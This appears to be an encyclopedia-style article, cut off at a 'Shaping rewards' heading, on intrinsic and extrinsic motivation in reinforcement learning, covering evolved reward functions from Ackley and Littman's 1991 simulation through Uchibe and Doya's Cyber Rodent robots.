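# Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation in evolved reward functions

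## What intrinsic and extrinsic mean, and how a reward function can evolve

In psychology, intrinsic motivation is the motivation to do something for its own sake, as in play or exploration. Extrinsic motivation is the motivation to do something for what it brings, such as food, money or praise. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, has borrowed both terms. The program receives a number at each moment, called its reward, and learns to behave in ways that make the total as large as possible. The rule that produces these numbers is the reward function. Usually a person writes it, but a computer can also search for one. The computer tries many reward functions, uses each to train a new learner over a simulated lifetime, scores the learners by a separate measure of success, and keeps the reward functions whose learners scored best.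 This search loosely resembles how animals evolved to find sugar pleasant and injury painful.

Researchers have run searches of this kind since 1991. The winning reward function often rewards play, exploration or intermediate steps as well as success. Whether those additional rewards count as "intrinsic" depends on the definition, and psychologists and computer scientists have not always used the same one.

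### Agents, rewards and values

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called the agent, and whatever it interacts with is its environment. For example, an agent might be in square 3 of a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5, with food in square 5. The agent's state is its situation at a given moment, which here is the square it stands in. At each time step it takes an action, which here is a move left or right (a move into an end wall leaves it where it is). It then receives a reward of 1 if it reaches the food and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule that links each state to an action, and the best policy in this corridor is to move right every time.

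The agent tries to maximise the total of its future rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. Suppose each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth. Under the best policy, square 4 then has a value of 1, because the next move brings the food, while square 3 has a value of 0.9, square 2 has 0.81 and square 1 has about 0.73. The agent has to estimate these values from experience, and the estimates make up its value function. A move from square 2 to square 3 earns no reward, but it raises the reward the agent expects, and many algorithms treat that rise as if it were a reward. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) gives the example of TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that could in effect reward an early move immediately for an advance that the move made possible much later.

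Psychologists distinguish primary reward, which is built in from the start of life, from secondary reward, which events acquire by predicting primary reward. For example, a dog comes to love the sound of the tin opener because it predicts food. In a reinforcement-learning agent, the reward function supplies primary reward and the value function supplies secondary reward.

### Monkeys, puzzles and drives

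In 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys would work for hours at complicated mechanical puzzles without a reward. He proposed an intrinsic drive to manipulate things, which is apparently the first use of "intrinsic" in this sense. Four years later Butler and Harlow rewarded monkeys in dimly lit quarters with a look through a door into the next room. The monkeys quickly learned to solve puzzles for this reward and, according to Macmillan's *Brain Maintenance*, found a toy train more rewarding to look at than a bowl of fruit.

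Clark Hull's drive theory, then one of the two dominant theories of behaviour, could not easily explain such animals. Hull traced all behaviour to bodily needs. A lack of food or water creates a primary drive, which energises behaviour, and any behaviour that reduces the drive becomes more likely next time. A neutral event that repeatedly accompanies this reduction becomes rewarding too, by secondary reinforcement. On this account, a curious monkey must have learned its curiosity because looking around had led to food or safety often enough.

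In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues reviewed the evidence against the idea that the urge to explore is learned by association with rewards such as food. Some of it shows only that the urge is strong. Hungry rats will, under certain conditions, explore an unfamiliar space rather than eat, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach a new one. A learned reward might be just as strong, so these results don't settle where the urge comes from. Two other observations bear on its origin more directly. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to associate exploring with being fed. And a secondary reward loses its force unless the primary reward keeps following it, whereas the chance to explore remains rewarding without that reinforcement.

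One way to repair Hull's theory was to add drives for curiosity, manipulation and activity. Robert White objected in 1959 that these would hardly be drives in Hull's sense. They don't arise from a bodily deficit, they have no clear end point like a meal, and an animal that seeks out novelty seems to be raising the drive when it should be reducing it. White instead grouped such behaviour under competence, meaning effective interaction with the environment, and called the urge towards it effectance motivation.

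Computer scientists later adopted the definitions in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations* (Ryan and Deci, 2000). A person is intrinsically motivated when they do something because it is "inherently interesting or enjoyable", and extrinsically motivated when they do it because it leads to a "separable outcome". A student may do homework out of curiosity or to win a parent's approval, and may work equally hard in either case. Ryan and Deci explain that the concept of intrinsic motivation arose in reaction to two theories. B. F. Skinner held that separable rewards such as food or money motivate all behaviour, so his critics pointed to activities whose reward lay in the activity itself. Hull's critics pointed to activities that satisfied psychological needs instead of bodily ones. In the laboratory, experimenters usually measure intrinsic motivation by announcing that the task is over, leaving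 the participant alone with it and other things to do, and timing how long the participant goes back to it.

None of this carries over directly to a learning program. A reinforcement-learning agent chooses actions based on the reward it expects, and it receives the same kind of number for entering a new square as for eating. Any distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation in such an agent must therefore lie in the reward function or in how that function came about.

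### Why the skin is not the boundary

In the standard diagram of reinforcement learning, rewards come from the environment. This suggests a simple rule that rewards from outside the agent are extrinsic and rewards the agent generates itself are intrinsic.

The rule rests on a misreading of the diagram. Barto points out that the agent in the diagram is only the part of the animal that learns from reward, and that its environment includes the rest of the body as well as the outside world. An apple is outside the animal, but the reward signal, the quantity that drives learning, comes from neurons in the animal's brain. So does the signal that follows a new sight or a solved puzzle. Since all of an animal's reward signals arise inside it, drawing the line between agent and environment at the skin would make every reward intrinsic.

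The rule still fails if we classify rewards by what triggers the signal. Food is much more rewarding to a hungry animal than to a full one, so even a clearly extrinsic reward depends on an internal state. Harlow's puzzles, an example of intrinsic reward, were external objects. Barto allows that internal conditions may play a larger, or at least a different, part in intrinsic reward, because novelty and surprise depend on what the animal remembers and expects. But this is only a typical difference, and it won't separate intrinsic from extrinsic reward in every case.

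### Why intrinsic reward is not secondary reward

Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, class intrinsic reward as primary, meaning that the agent has it from the start of its life. They cite evidence from newborns to reject the rule that extrinsic reward is primary and intrinsic reward secondary. Under that rule, food would be rewarding by nature and exploration by association, much as Hull supposed. Intrinsic reward can also produce secondary rewards. If new rooms are rewarding, a door handle that leads to new rooms becomes rewarding through learning, just as the tin opener does.

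Nobody in this dispute doubted that exploration is useful. Cautious exploration helps an animal find food and know its escape routes when it needs them. The disagreement was about where the connection between exploring and benefit got made, in the animal's own experience or in the history of its species. Barto draws a parallel between the two. An event acquires secondary reward by predicting primary reward within one life. An activity acquires primary reward by predicting reproductive success over many generations. (He also grants that learned reward may drive some behaviour that people would call intrinsically motivated, so the argument shows only that intrinsic reward need not be secondary.)

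### Two searches, one inside the other

The economists Samuelson and Swinkels asked in 2006 why people want anything besides descendants, given that descendants are what evolution counts. Singh and colleagues turned a question of this kind into an optimisation problem with two searches, one nested in the other. The inner one is ordinary learning: within a single lifetime, an agent looks for behaviour that earns a lot of reward under the reward function it has. The outer search runs across many lifetimes and looks for the reward function itself. Its target is

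$$r^{*}=\arg\max_{r\in R_A}\ \mathbb{E}_{e\sim P}\ \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\langle A(r),\,e\rangle}\,[F(h)].$$

$A$ is an agent with a specified learning method, memory and senses. $R_A$ is the set of candidate reward functions for that agent, and $r$ is one of them. $P$ is a probability distribution over environments, and $e$ is an environment drawn from it. The expression $\langle A(r), e\rangle$ stands for $A$ living in $e$ while it learns from $r$. The resulting history $h$ is a complete record of what the agent observed and did. The fitness function $F$ turns a whole history into one number. Each $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, over environments and then over the histories possible in each, since chance can give the same agent different histories in the same environment. The $\arg\max$ selects the reward function with the highest average fitness, which is the optimal reward function $r^{*}$. It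 is optimal for one agent, one set of candidates and one distribution of environments, and changing any of these may change which reward function is optimal.

A program can estimate the average for a given $r$ by simulating many lifetimes and taking the mean fitness. For each lifetime, it draws an environment, starts the agent with nothing learned, runs it to the end of its life and records its fitness. Any method that compares candidate reward functions will work, including trying them all, because the formula doesn't require mutation or breeding.

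The agent learns from $r$ at each step. It doesn't need to perceive $F$, just as an animal doesn't perceive how many grandchildren it will eventually have.

Which reward function evolves depends as much on the environments as on the fitness function. If the food in the corridor were instead in square 1 for half of all lives and in square 5 for the other half, and never moved during a life, a reward for standing in square 5 would mislead half the agents. A reward for eating would suit all of them, and each could learn which way to walk. Singh and colleagues expected that, in general, the reward function would capture what is common across environments, and the value function what is specific to the agent's own environment. The agent's make-up is also the same in every life, so a good reward function can fit the learner's quirks as well as the world's.

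### What the formula guarantees

The fitness-based reward, $r_F$, is the most literal translation of fitness into reward, and the candidate a sensible engineer would write down first. Its sum over a lifetime equals the fitness of that lifetime. If fitness is the number of children, $r_F$ is 1 at each birth and 0 the rest of the time.

Write $J(r)$ for the expected fitness of the agent when it learns from $r$. As long as $r_F$ belongs to the set $R_A$,

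$$J(r^{*})=\max_{r\in R_A}J(r)\ \ge\ J(r_F).$$

The best reward function therefore never does worse than the fitness-based one, provided the fitness-based one is among the candidates. This is true by definition and doesn't show whether any other candidate does better.

The corridor with food at a random end shows both possibilities. Suppose a life lasts six steps, starting from square 3, and fitness is 1 if the agent eats and 0 if it does not. The agent knows the corridor's layout and can plan six steps ahead, but assumes that a square holds no food until it has eaten there. With $r_F$ it expects no reward from any plan, so it moves at random and reaches the food in time in 29 lives out of 64, or about 45%. If the agent also gets a small reward for each square it enters for the first time, the plan that earns the most of this bonus is to walk to one end and then back to the other. This takes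 exactly six steps, so the agent finds the food in every life. The bonus more than doubles average fitness, even though entering new squares does not itself count toward fitness.

If the agent has a better model of its world, and knows from birth that the food is equally likely to be at either end, it makes the same walk from end to end with $r_F$ alone, because that plan is certain to reach the food. Its fitness is already 1, the maximum, so no other reward function can improve on it. The exploration bonus has lost its advantage because the agent changed, while the corridor, the fitness function and the candidates stayed the same.

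The inequality holds for true averages, but in real experiments a search has only estimates from a limited number of lives. With thousands of candidates, part of the apparent winner's score may be due to luck, and its true average could even be lower than that of $r_F$. Running the winner through new lifetimes can check for this. The guarantee also covers only the distribution $P$, so the evolved reward function may do worse than $r_F$ in an environment that the search never sampled.

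### Two uses of "extrinsic"

Singh and colleagues call a reward extrinsic when it is for an event directly and immediately related to fitness, such as eating, and intrinsic when it is for behaviour more remotely related to fitness. They see the difference as one of degree. Both kinds are primary rewards, and the outer search sets the size of both.

Most deep-learning papers use the word differently. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, describe extrinsic reward as an incentive that comes from an external source and relates directly to the desired task. It is the score in a video game, say, or a point for each object that a robot arm puts in the right place. The usage is not new, as Barto and colleagues had used "extrinsic" for task-defining reward in 2004. According to Yu and colleagues, a common way to combine the two kinds is a weighted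 sum,

$$r=\lambda\, r_{\text{int}}+(1-\lambda)\, r_{\text{ext}},$$

where $r_{\text{int}}$ is the intrinsic reward, $r_{\text{ext}}$ the extrinsic one, and $\lambda$ a number between 0 and 1. At $\lambda=0$ the agent learns from the task reward alone. When an outer search enters such a set-up, $r_{\text{ext}}$ typically stays as the designer wrote it, and its total over a run serves as the score for the search. The extrinsic reward then plays the part of fitness, and the search can alter only what goes on top of it.

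The two uses often agree. A bonus for entering new squares is intrinsic under both. They differ on a bonus for reaching square 4 in the original corridor, where food is always in square 5. In a deep-learning paper, this bonus would probably count as intrinsic because it is not part of the task reward, or as a shaping reward if the designer built it to leave the best behaviour unchanged. In the sense used by Singh and colleagues, it is very nearly extrinsic because square 4 is one step from the food. The reward for eating is extrinsic in both senses, but in the deep-learning scheme it is there before the search begins, while a search that follows Singh and colleagues' scheme could also make it larger, smaller or even negative.

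## Simulated animals that inherit their own sense of good and bad (1991 and 1996)

*Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1991) simulated a world of animals that each inherited a way of judging their own situation. Births and deaths determined which ways of judging lasted. *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (Batali and Grundy, 1996) applied the idea to worlds small enough for a reader to check an evolved reward state by state. These earliest searches did not start from a ready-made reward for eating. They examined how learning and evolution affect each other, and did not set out to separate intrinsic from extrinsic motivation.

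### Evolutionary reinforcement learning, step by step

Ackley and Littman's animals live on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores, walls, and trees to hide in. Each animal has two small neural networks, which turn inputs into outputs using adjustable numbers called weights. The evaluation network takes in what the animal can see nearby, along with internal conditions such as its energy, and produces one number for how good the situation is. The action network takes the same inputs and picks a direction to move in. The animal's genes set the weights of the evaluation network for life, but only the starting weights of the action network.

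Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, a review, describe what happens at each time step:

1. The evaluation network scores the current situation.
2. The program subtracts the score from the step before.
3. If the score has risen, the program adjusts the action network to make the last action more likely in that situation. If the score has fallen, it makes the action less likely.
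4. The adjusted action network chooses the next move.

The reward at time $t$ is therefore

$$r_t = E(x_t) - E(x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is what the animal senses at that time and $E$ is its evaluation network. Suppose the network gives 0.3 for open ground and 0.7 for open ground with a plant close by. A step that brings the plant close earns 0.4, and the animal becomes more likely to repeat it. A step away again earns −0.4, so walking back and forth gains nothing.

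This kind of evaluation network resembles an inborn value function. The agent in the previous section's corridor had to learn from experience that moving from square 2 to square 3 was progress towards the food, whereas one of these animals could be born treating such a move as progress.

An animal with enough energy reproduces by copying its genes with random mutations, and two neighbouring animals can also combine their genes. The young get the inherited weights but nothing their parents learned. The simulation has no explicit fitness function, such as the $F$ in Singh and colleagues' formula. Genes spread if the animals that carry them eat, escape the carnivores and breed.

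### Learning alone came close, evolution alone did not

Ackley and Littman measured roughly how long populations lasted before dying out when they both evolved and learned, only evolved, or only learned. According to Mitchell and Forrest, populations that did both lasted longest on average, those that only learned lasted almost as long, and those that only evolved died out much sooner.

Learning alone did surprisingly well, given that without evolution nothing had improved the animals' goals. Presumably some animals got useful goals by luck, and a useful goal may be easier to get by chance than a useful behaviour. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the 1991 world, and their version allows a rough count of the weights each requires. Each network has a separate input for plants in each of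 four directions. The evaluation network has one output, so four positive weights are enough to make plants attractive in any direction. The action network has two outputs that together code the direction of movement, so walking towards a plant in any direction takes eight suitable weights.

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt the world partly because the original paper left out learning rates and many other settings, and gave no measure of how much the results varied between runs. They ran 4,000 trials of each kind of population, stopping any trial that reached 2,000 steps. They also tried animals whose two networks they had replaced with short lists of soft if-then rules. The mean survival times, in steps, were:

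| Kind of animal | Evolution and learning | Learning alone | Evolution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 1,075 | 1,015 | 837 |
| If-then rules | 1,277 | 1,149 | 1,013 |

The order matches the 1991 result in both rows. The lead of 60 steps in the first row is small, but with 4,000 trials on each side it is well beyond chance. A population that wandered at random lasted 864 steps, longer than the neural networks that evolved without learning, so in short runs evolving behaviour directly did not help the neural networks. The rule lists also did better with learning alone than the neural networks did with both learning and evolution, so the form of the learner mattered at least as much as adding evolution.

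All these figures measure the survival of populations, which can differ from the success of individuals. Kevin Kelly reports in his popular book *Out of Control* that Ackley once edited the genes of some successful animals by hand. The edited animals did better individually than any before them, but their populations were always smaller, and Ackley doubted they would last more than 300 generations.

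### The Baldwin effect and shielding

Animals don't pass on what they learn, but learning can still influence which genes spread. Suppose a skill is useful in every generation and each animal has to learn it. An animal born with part of the skill has less to learn and so tends to leave more young. Over many generations, the skill can become innate. This is the Baldwin effect, named after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who described it in 1896.

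In 1987, Hinton and Nowlan built a minimal model of how learning can guide evolution. Each individual has 20 genes, and each gene is right, wrong or open to learning. Only the complete correct set counts as a success, and there are $2^{20}$ possible sets, or about a million. Individuals guess values for their open genes up to 1,000 times, and those that succeed sooner are fitter. An individual with ten genes right and ten open has 1,024 combinations to guess from and about a 62% chance of succeeding. With eleven right and nine open, the chance is about 86%. Each additional correct gene therefore raises fitness, whereas without learning it would have no benefit until all 20 were right. Mitchell and Forrest report that evolution found the full set only when individuals could learn.

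As Batali and Grundy point out, Hinton and Nowlan themselves decided when a learner had reached the solution. Ackley and Littman's animals also had to inherit that judgement, which added a second stage to the account.

Ackley and Littman traced the food-related genes of one successful population through its history. In early generations, the genes that made the evaluation network favour nearby food varied little from animal to animal, while the genes for the starting weights of the action network varied more. Later the pattern reversed. Variation roughly indicates how strongly natural selection is acting on a gene, because selection removes harmful mutations while those that make little difference accumulate. So the early animals needed to like food because they had to learn to approach it, whereas their descendants approached it from birth and liking it less did them little harm.

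This has a danger, which Ackley and Littman called shielding. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo describe it as a good inborn action network protecting a bad learning network from selection. Once animals walk to food by instinct, a mutation that weakens or reverses their liking for food may do them little harm, so selection may not remove it and their goals can decay. But the animals still learn from those goals. In time, this learning may weaken the instinct that had kept them alive, or mislead them in situations their instincts don't cover. Ackley and Littman attributed the population's long survival partly to the Baldwin effect and its eventual extinction partly to shielding.

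This account rests on the history of a single population. Mitchell and Forrest noted in 1993 that nobody had fully analysed the Baldwin effect in this world or measured its strength. The 2026 trials can't resolve this because they stopped at 2,000 steps, and the 1991 effects appeared in runs of more than three million steps.

### Three worlds with sixteen states

Ackley and Littman's animals had a great advantage because their evaluation networks received their health and energy as inputs, which determined which animals died and which bred. Batali and Grundy wanted to know whether a useful reward could evolve when no input was so clearly tied to fitness.

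Each of their three worlds has sixteen states, numbered 0 to 15, and four actions. An action takes the agent to a new state, which adds −1, 0 or +1 to the agent's fitness. The agent perceives only the state's number, as four binary digits, and never its own fitness.

- In count-flip, each action flips one of the four digits. A number with two 1s is worth +1, one with three or four 1s is worth −1, and the rest are worth 0.
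- In mod-inc, the actions add 0, 1, 2 or 3 to the number, starting again from 0 after 15. Fitness runs −1, 0, +1 and repeats.
- In small-world, every action moves the agent one, two or three states forward, by an amount that depends on the state as well as the action. States 0, 4, 8 and 12 are worth +1, states 1, 5, 9 and 13 are worth −1, and the rest are worth 0.

The simplest learners worked much like Ackley and Littman's animals. Each had an action network and a reinforcement network. The reinforcement network stayed fixed for life and gave each new state a number between 0 and 1. If the number was above 0.5, the program made the agent more likely to repeat its last action in the state where it had taken it, and otherwise made it less likely to do so. Each agent lived through 100 or 500 rounds, meeting every state once per round. A population had 60 agents, and those with higher average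 fitness were more likely to pass their inherited weights, with mutations, to the next generation. Batali and Grundy ran each combination of world and agent ten times.

They then compared the output of the evolved reinforcement networks with the fitness of each state. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly together, and 0 would mean no such tendency. For the simplest learners, the average correlation levelled off near 0.25 in count-flip, reached 0.4 in mod-inc and rose to just over 0.7 in small-world. Longer lives did not raise it. Small-world is the easiest of the three to judge because the last two binary digits of a state's number determine its fitness, whereas all four matter in count-flip.

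Learning reliably helped only in small-world. After 200 generations, agents with fixed behaviour averaged 0.44 per action there, while the simplest learners averaged 0.58 with 100 rounds and 0.63 with 500. The highest possible average was 0.75. In count-flip, the learners did slightly worse than agents with fixed behaviour (0.60 against 0.69 with 100 rounds), and in mod-inc there was no clear difference. A learner's early mistakes lower its fitness, so it has to gain enough from learning to make up for them.

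The Baldwin effect appeared in small-world too. The first generation gained nothing from learning because its rewards were random. By generation 20, learning improved the agents' behaviour. Another type of agent learned to predict the reward for each action. In one long run with these agents, newborns of generation 400 did better than agents of generation 20 had done after 100 rounds of learning.

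Batali and Grundy also gave every newborn a random network for choosing actions, so that agents could inherit a reward but no behaviour. If shielding occurs, and inherited behaviour protects bad rewards from selection, this change should make the evolved rewards more accurate. The rewards did become more accurate in the agents that predicted reward, but in the simplest learners the correlation between reward and fitness was about the same as before. The result gives shielding some support from outside the 1991 world, but only in one of the two types of agent.

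### A reward that is wrong about fitness

Batali and Grundy published the complete reinforcement network of one of the simplest learners, from generation 200 in small-world. Its outputs are close to 1 for all four of the best states and low for all four of the harmful ones. But it also outputs 0.99 for state 2, 1.00 for state 10 and 0.75 for state 14, which are all worth 0. In effect, the network rewards even-numbered states, except state 6.

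The mistake about state 14 is useful when the agent is in state 12, where it has these choices:

| Action | New state | Fitness of new state | Output of reinforcement network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | −1 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 14 | 0 | 0.745 |
| 2 | 15 | 0 | 0.000 |
| 3 | 13 | −1 | 0.005 |

No action leads to a state worth +1, so the best the agent can do is avoid state 13. If the network rewarded only the best states, it would discourage all four actions equally, and the agent would have no reason to avoid state 13. Because the network overrates state 14, the agent learns to take action 1. Likewise, the reward for state 2 steers the agent away from state 1 when it is in state 0, and the reward for state 10 steers it away from state 9 when it is in state 8.

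Batali and Grundy examined another agent from small-world, of the type that predicts reward. Its reinforcement network was almost identical, including the low output for state 6, so the result was probably not peculiar to one agent.

If the first agent had taken its most likely action in each of the sixteen states, it would have earned a total of 1 before learning from this reward and 10 afterwards, out of a possible 12. It loses the other 2 in states 7 and 11 because of the distortion. From state 7, the agent could reach state 8, worth +1, or state 10, worth 0. The network gives both an output of 1.00, and the agent settled on state 10. From state 11, it settled on state 14 when it could have reached state 12.

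Batali and Grundy conclude that for these learners a distorted reward has advantages over an accurate one. They based this on inspecting individual agents, and did not replace an evolved network with an exact one to compare them. A rough count for this agent suggests that the two would perform almost equally well. If only the four best states were rewarded, the agent would choose more or less at random in states 0, 4, 8 and 12, and so lose 1.5 per round on average. But it would no longer go wrong in states 7 and 11, and so would gain 2. An evolved reward can therefore measure fitness inaccurately and still be very useful to a learner, but this example doesn't show that it works better than a correct one.

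Some of the distortion comes from the learner. Fitness in these worlds has three levels, but the simplest learner only registers whether the reward is above 0.5. Two levels of reward can't teach it the best action in every state. To guide it safely out of state 0, the network must reward state 2 or state 3. But the agent can also reach both states from state 1, where the right choice is state 4, and the learner would rate a rewarded state 2 or 3 just as highly as state 4.

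Batali and Grundy found a stranger case in a third type of agent, which learns to predict the state each action will lead to and chooses the action whose predicted state has the highest reinforcement output. In one such agent, the output is 0.004 for state 0, which is worth +1, and 0.009 for state 14, which is worth 0. The agent can reach either state from state 13. It wrongly predicts that the action leading to state 0 will lead to state 8, which has one of the highest outputs, so it takes that action and earns the +1. An agent with the same reinforcement outputs but correct predictions would usually have gone to state 14.

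## Robots with separate intrinsic and extrinsic rewards (2007 and 2008)

In 2007 and 2008, two groups of roboticists divided reward into an intrinsic and an extrinsic part before the evolutionary search began. They wrote the extrinsic reward by hand and used evolution to find an intrinsic reward that would help the robot learn. They tried three ways for the two rewards to share control of learning. A group in Rome used each reward in a different period of the robot's life. In Okinawa, Eiji Uchibe and Kenji Doya let a robot pursue its intrinsic reward as long as it got enough extrinsic reward. With Stefan Elfwing, they also tried adding the two rewards together in a form that can't change which behaviour is best.

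### Skills in childhood, tasks in adulthood

Some earlier programs learned skills by practising how to cause "salient events", such as a change of light or sound. The designer chose these events, and the programs worked only in simple grid-like worlds. In *Evolving internal reinforcers for an intrinsically motivated reinforcement-learning robot*, Schembri, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2007) let evolution choose the events instead. They also used neural networks so that their simulated robot could handle continuous, noisy sensor input.

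The robot's controller has two levels. Networks at the lower level learn individual skills, and the upper level learns which skill to use at each moment. During childhood, the robot has no task. Its genes specify internal reinforcers, rules that turn what the robot senses into reward, and the lower networks learn whatever behaviour earns that reward. Schembri and colleagues also began to explore a second kind of intrinsic motivation at this stage, based on how fast a skill is improving. It directs practice towards skills the robot is still getting better at.

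In adulthood, the robot receives extrinsic reward for tasks that require it to follow coloured paths on the floor, which it learns to do by combining its childhood skills. Only its success in these adult tasks counts towards fitness. Suppose one internal reinforcer rewards the robot when the floor ahead turns red, and another rewards it for turning on the spot. Both can produce plenty of reward in childhood, but the genes for the first are more likely to spread because reaching red areas is useful on a path with red sections, while spinning may be useless.

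The review *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning* (Baldassarre, 2019) explains why the two phases help researchers. An extrinsic motivation such as hunger is useful almost immediately, because it makes the animal eat. An intrinsic motivation produces knowledge and skills that become useful only later, so its value is hard to measure while it operates. If researchers separate the two phases, performance in the second measures what the robot learned in the first. A later robotics competition also used two phases, in which a simulated arm first played with objects without any goal or reward and then had to recreate particular arrangements of them.

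Schembri and colleagues showed in simulation that the approach works. The skills were meant to serve several tasks, which their companion paper, *Evolution and Learning in an Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning Robot* (2007), describes as a situation that real organisms face and artificial agents typically don't. The childhood reward therefore has to produce skills that suit the whole range of tasks the robot may meet, whereas a reward for a single task could simply be given for progress on that task.

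Which skills are worth learning also depends on how much time the adult has. Baldassarre describes a 2019 study by Del Verme and colleagues, who used a genetic algorithm to search for the best goals to practise before facing a range of tasks. The best goals changed with the time allowed for the later tasks and with the physical regularities of the environment, so a fixed rule for choosing what to practise could miss them. Evolution can adapt the rule, but this takes a lot of computation because every candidate has to go through a whole childhood and adulthood before it gets a score. Baldassarre judged in 2019 that the computation required still limited such searches to simple domains.

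### An intrinsic goal with extrinsic conditions

Uchibe and Doya's robots received both kinds of reward at the same time. They called the evolved part an exploratory reward in a preliminary paper, *Finding Exploratory Rewards by Embodied Evolution and Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, and an intrinsic reward in the full study, *Finding intrinsic rewards by embodied evolution and constrained reinforcement learning* (2008). Extrinsic again means directly linked to the task or to fitness.

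A robot with both could simply add them up. But the designer would then have to choose how much each one weighs, and a large enough gain in one could compensate for a loss in another. A robot might earn so much by exploring that it was worth letting its battery run down. Uchibe and Doya instead made the intrinsic reward the only thing to maximise and turned the extrinsic rewards into minimum requirements. In symbols, the robot looks for

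$$\max_{\theta}\ g_1(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_i(\theta)\ge G_i,\qquad i=2,\dots,m.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers that determine the robot's policy. Under that policy, $g_1$ is the long-run average of the intrinsic reward, and $g_2$ to $g_m$ are the long-run averages of the extrinsic rewards. The designer sets each threshold $G_i$.

Uchibe and Doya, in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning from Intrinsic and Extrinsic Rewards*, a book chapter of 2009, describe how the agent learns under these conditions:

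1. It acts for an episode and estimates the average of each reward.
2. For each reward, it also estimates the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to $\theta$ would raise that average fastest.
3. If every extrinsic average is safely above its threshold, it changes $\theta$ in the direction that raises the intrinsic average.
4. If some averages are at or below their thresholds, it removes from this change the part that would affect them. It then adds a correction that moves them back towards their thresholds.

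They tested the method in an artificial problem with three states, three actions, one intrinsic reward and three extrinsic rewards. All the thresholds were 0. In one state, a particular action earned an intrinsic reward of 2 and extrinsic rewards of 1, −1 and 0. An agent that learned from the sum of the four rewards preferred this action, which gave it a total of 2. It ended with the highest average intrinsic reward of the methods compared, but it broke the condition on the second extrinsic reward. The constrained agent gave up this action and found the best policy that met all three conditions. Another agent followed a cruder rule, pursuing an extrinsic reward whenever that reward's condition failed and the intrinsic reward otherwise. It met the conditions more slowly than the constrained agent and then largely failed to increase its intrinsic reward, because it rarely pursued it.

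A sum with a heavier weight on the second extrinsic reward would also have discouraged the tempting action. In fact, the two schemes are closely related. At the best policy that meets the conditions, no small change to $\theta$ would improve the weighted sum

$$g_1(\theta)+\sum_{i=2}^{m}\mu_i\,g_i(\theta),\qquad \mu_i\ge 0,$$

where the weight $\mu_i$ is zero for any condition that the policy meets with room to spare. The designer chooses the required amount of each extrinsic reward, and the weights follow from that. Once the robot gets enough food on average, more food counts for nothing.

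The thresholds still shape the behaviour. In a second simulation in the chapter, a robot arm could touch a circle, a star, a square or a triangle. Its intrinsic reward, which stayed the same throughout, was for being near any of them. With no constraints, the arm learned to touch objects in general. One extrinsic reward then kept its joint angles within limits, while another was positive for the square, negative for the star and zero for the other two. With both thresholds at 0, the arm learned to avoid the star after about 1,000 episodes. When Uchibe and Doya raised the threshold for touching objects to 0.5, it gradually stopped touching anything but the square, because no other object could meet the threshold.

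This simulation also shows that "extrinsic" is partly a label for a role in the algorithm. The chapter describes intrinsic reward as usually computed by the agent from internal information such as its sensory inputs. Yet in the simulation, the limits on the arm's own joints count as extrinsic, while the distance to an outside object determines the intrinsic reward. Singh and colleagues found the scheme technically interesting but thought its connection to the psychological meanings of the two words was unclear. Uchibe and Doya did have a question from psychology in mind, whether extrinsic rewards can interfere with intrinsically motivated learning, and they offered constraints as a first step towards studying it.

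*Redeeming intrinsic rewards via constrained optimization* (2022) again uses constraints, this time in deep reinforcement learning. Its method automatically lowers the weight of the intrinsic reward when exploration is unnecessary and raises it when exploration is needed. This improved performance consistently across 61 Atari games.

### Evolution in a colony of real robots

Uchibe and Doya ran the evolutionary experiment on physical robots called Cyber Rodents. Each is 22 centimetres long, weighs 1.75 kilograms and moves on two wheels. It has a camera, a magnetic jaw that latches onto battery packs to recharge, and an infrared port for exchanging data with another robot. Recharging is roughly equivalent to eating, and exchanging data to mating.

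They used embodied evolution, in which the robots reproduce among themselves without a central program that ranks them. Watson, Ficici and Pollack introduced the method in 2002 with eight small robots that learned to approach a light. Each robot broadcast its genes, more often if it was doing well, and others within range could pick them up. In his doctoral thesis from the same project, *Embodied Evolution of Learning Ability* (2007), Elfwing points out that complex tasks need a larger population than most laboratories have robots. He therefore put a subpopulation of virtual agents inside each robot and let them take turns controlling it. In the final version of his framework, an agent could reproduce only by exchanging genes with an agent in another robot, and its chance of having offspring depended on its energy level when they mated, not on an explicit fitness score.

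For the 2008 study, Uchibe and Doya put three Cyber Rodents in a 6 by 5 metre arena with four obstacles and many battery packs. The extrinsic rewards, for avoiding collisions, capturing battery packs and mating, were fixed. Genes determined the intrinsic reward, which depended on what the robot sensed. The robots learned slowly and took longer to learn to avoid obstacles than in earlier experiments with other algorithms, but after about 130 minutes all three were foraging well enough to keep themselves running in that arena.

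The colony evolved intrinsic rewards for seeing battery packs and other robots, which encouraged the robots to approach both. The extrinsic rewards for recharging and mating arrive only on success, so a robot that relied on them would have to reach a battery pack or a partner by chance before it could learn from them. A reward for seeing one lets the robot start learning before it gets there. In this respect, the evolved rewards resemble the liking for nearby plants that Ackley and Littman's animals inherited.

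But this reward was useful only because of its constraints. When Uchibe and Doya removed them, the robot wandered around the arena. Seeing a battery pack does not recharge a robot, and the intrinsic reward alone did not require it to dock. The experiment therefore can't show that evolution would find a sensible balance between looking for food and eating it, because the designers had already guaranteed a reward for eating and a minimum amount of it. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, left the reward for eating to evolution as well. Their simulated agents inherit the whole reward function from a parent, with mutations, and those that maintain their energy live longer and have more children. Positive rewards for food evolved without being designed in.

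### Shaping rewards

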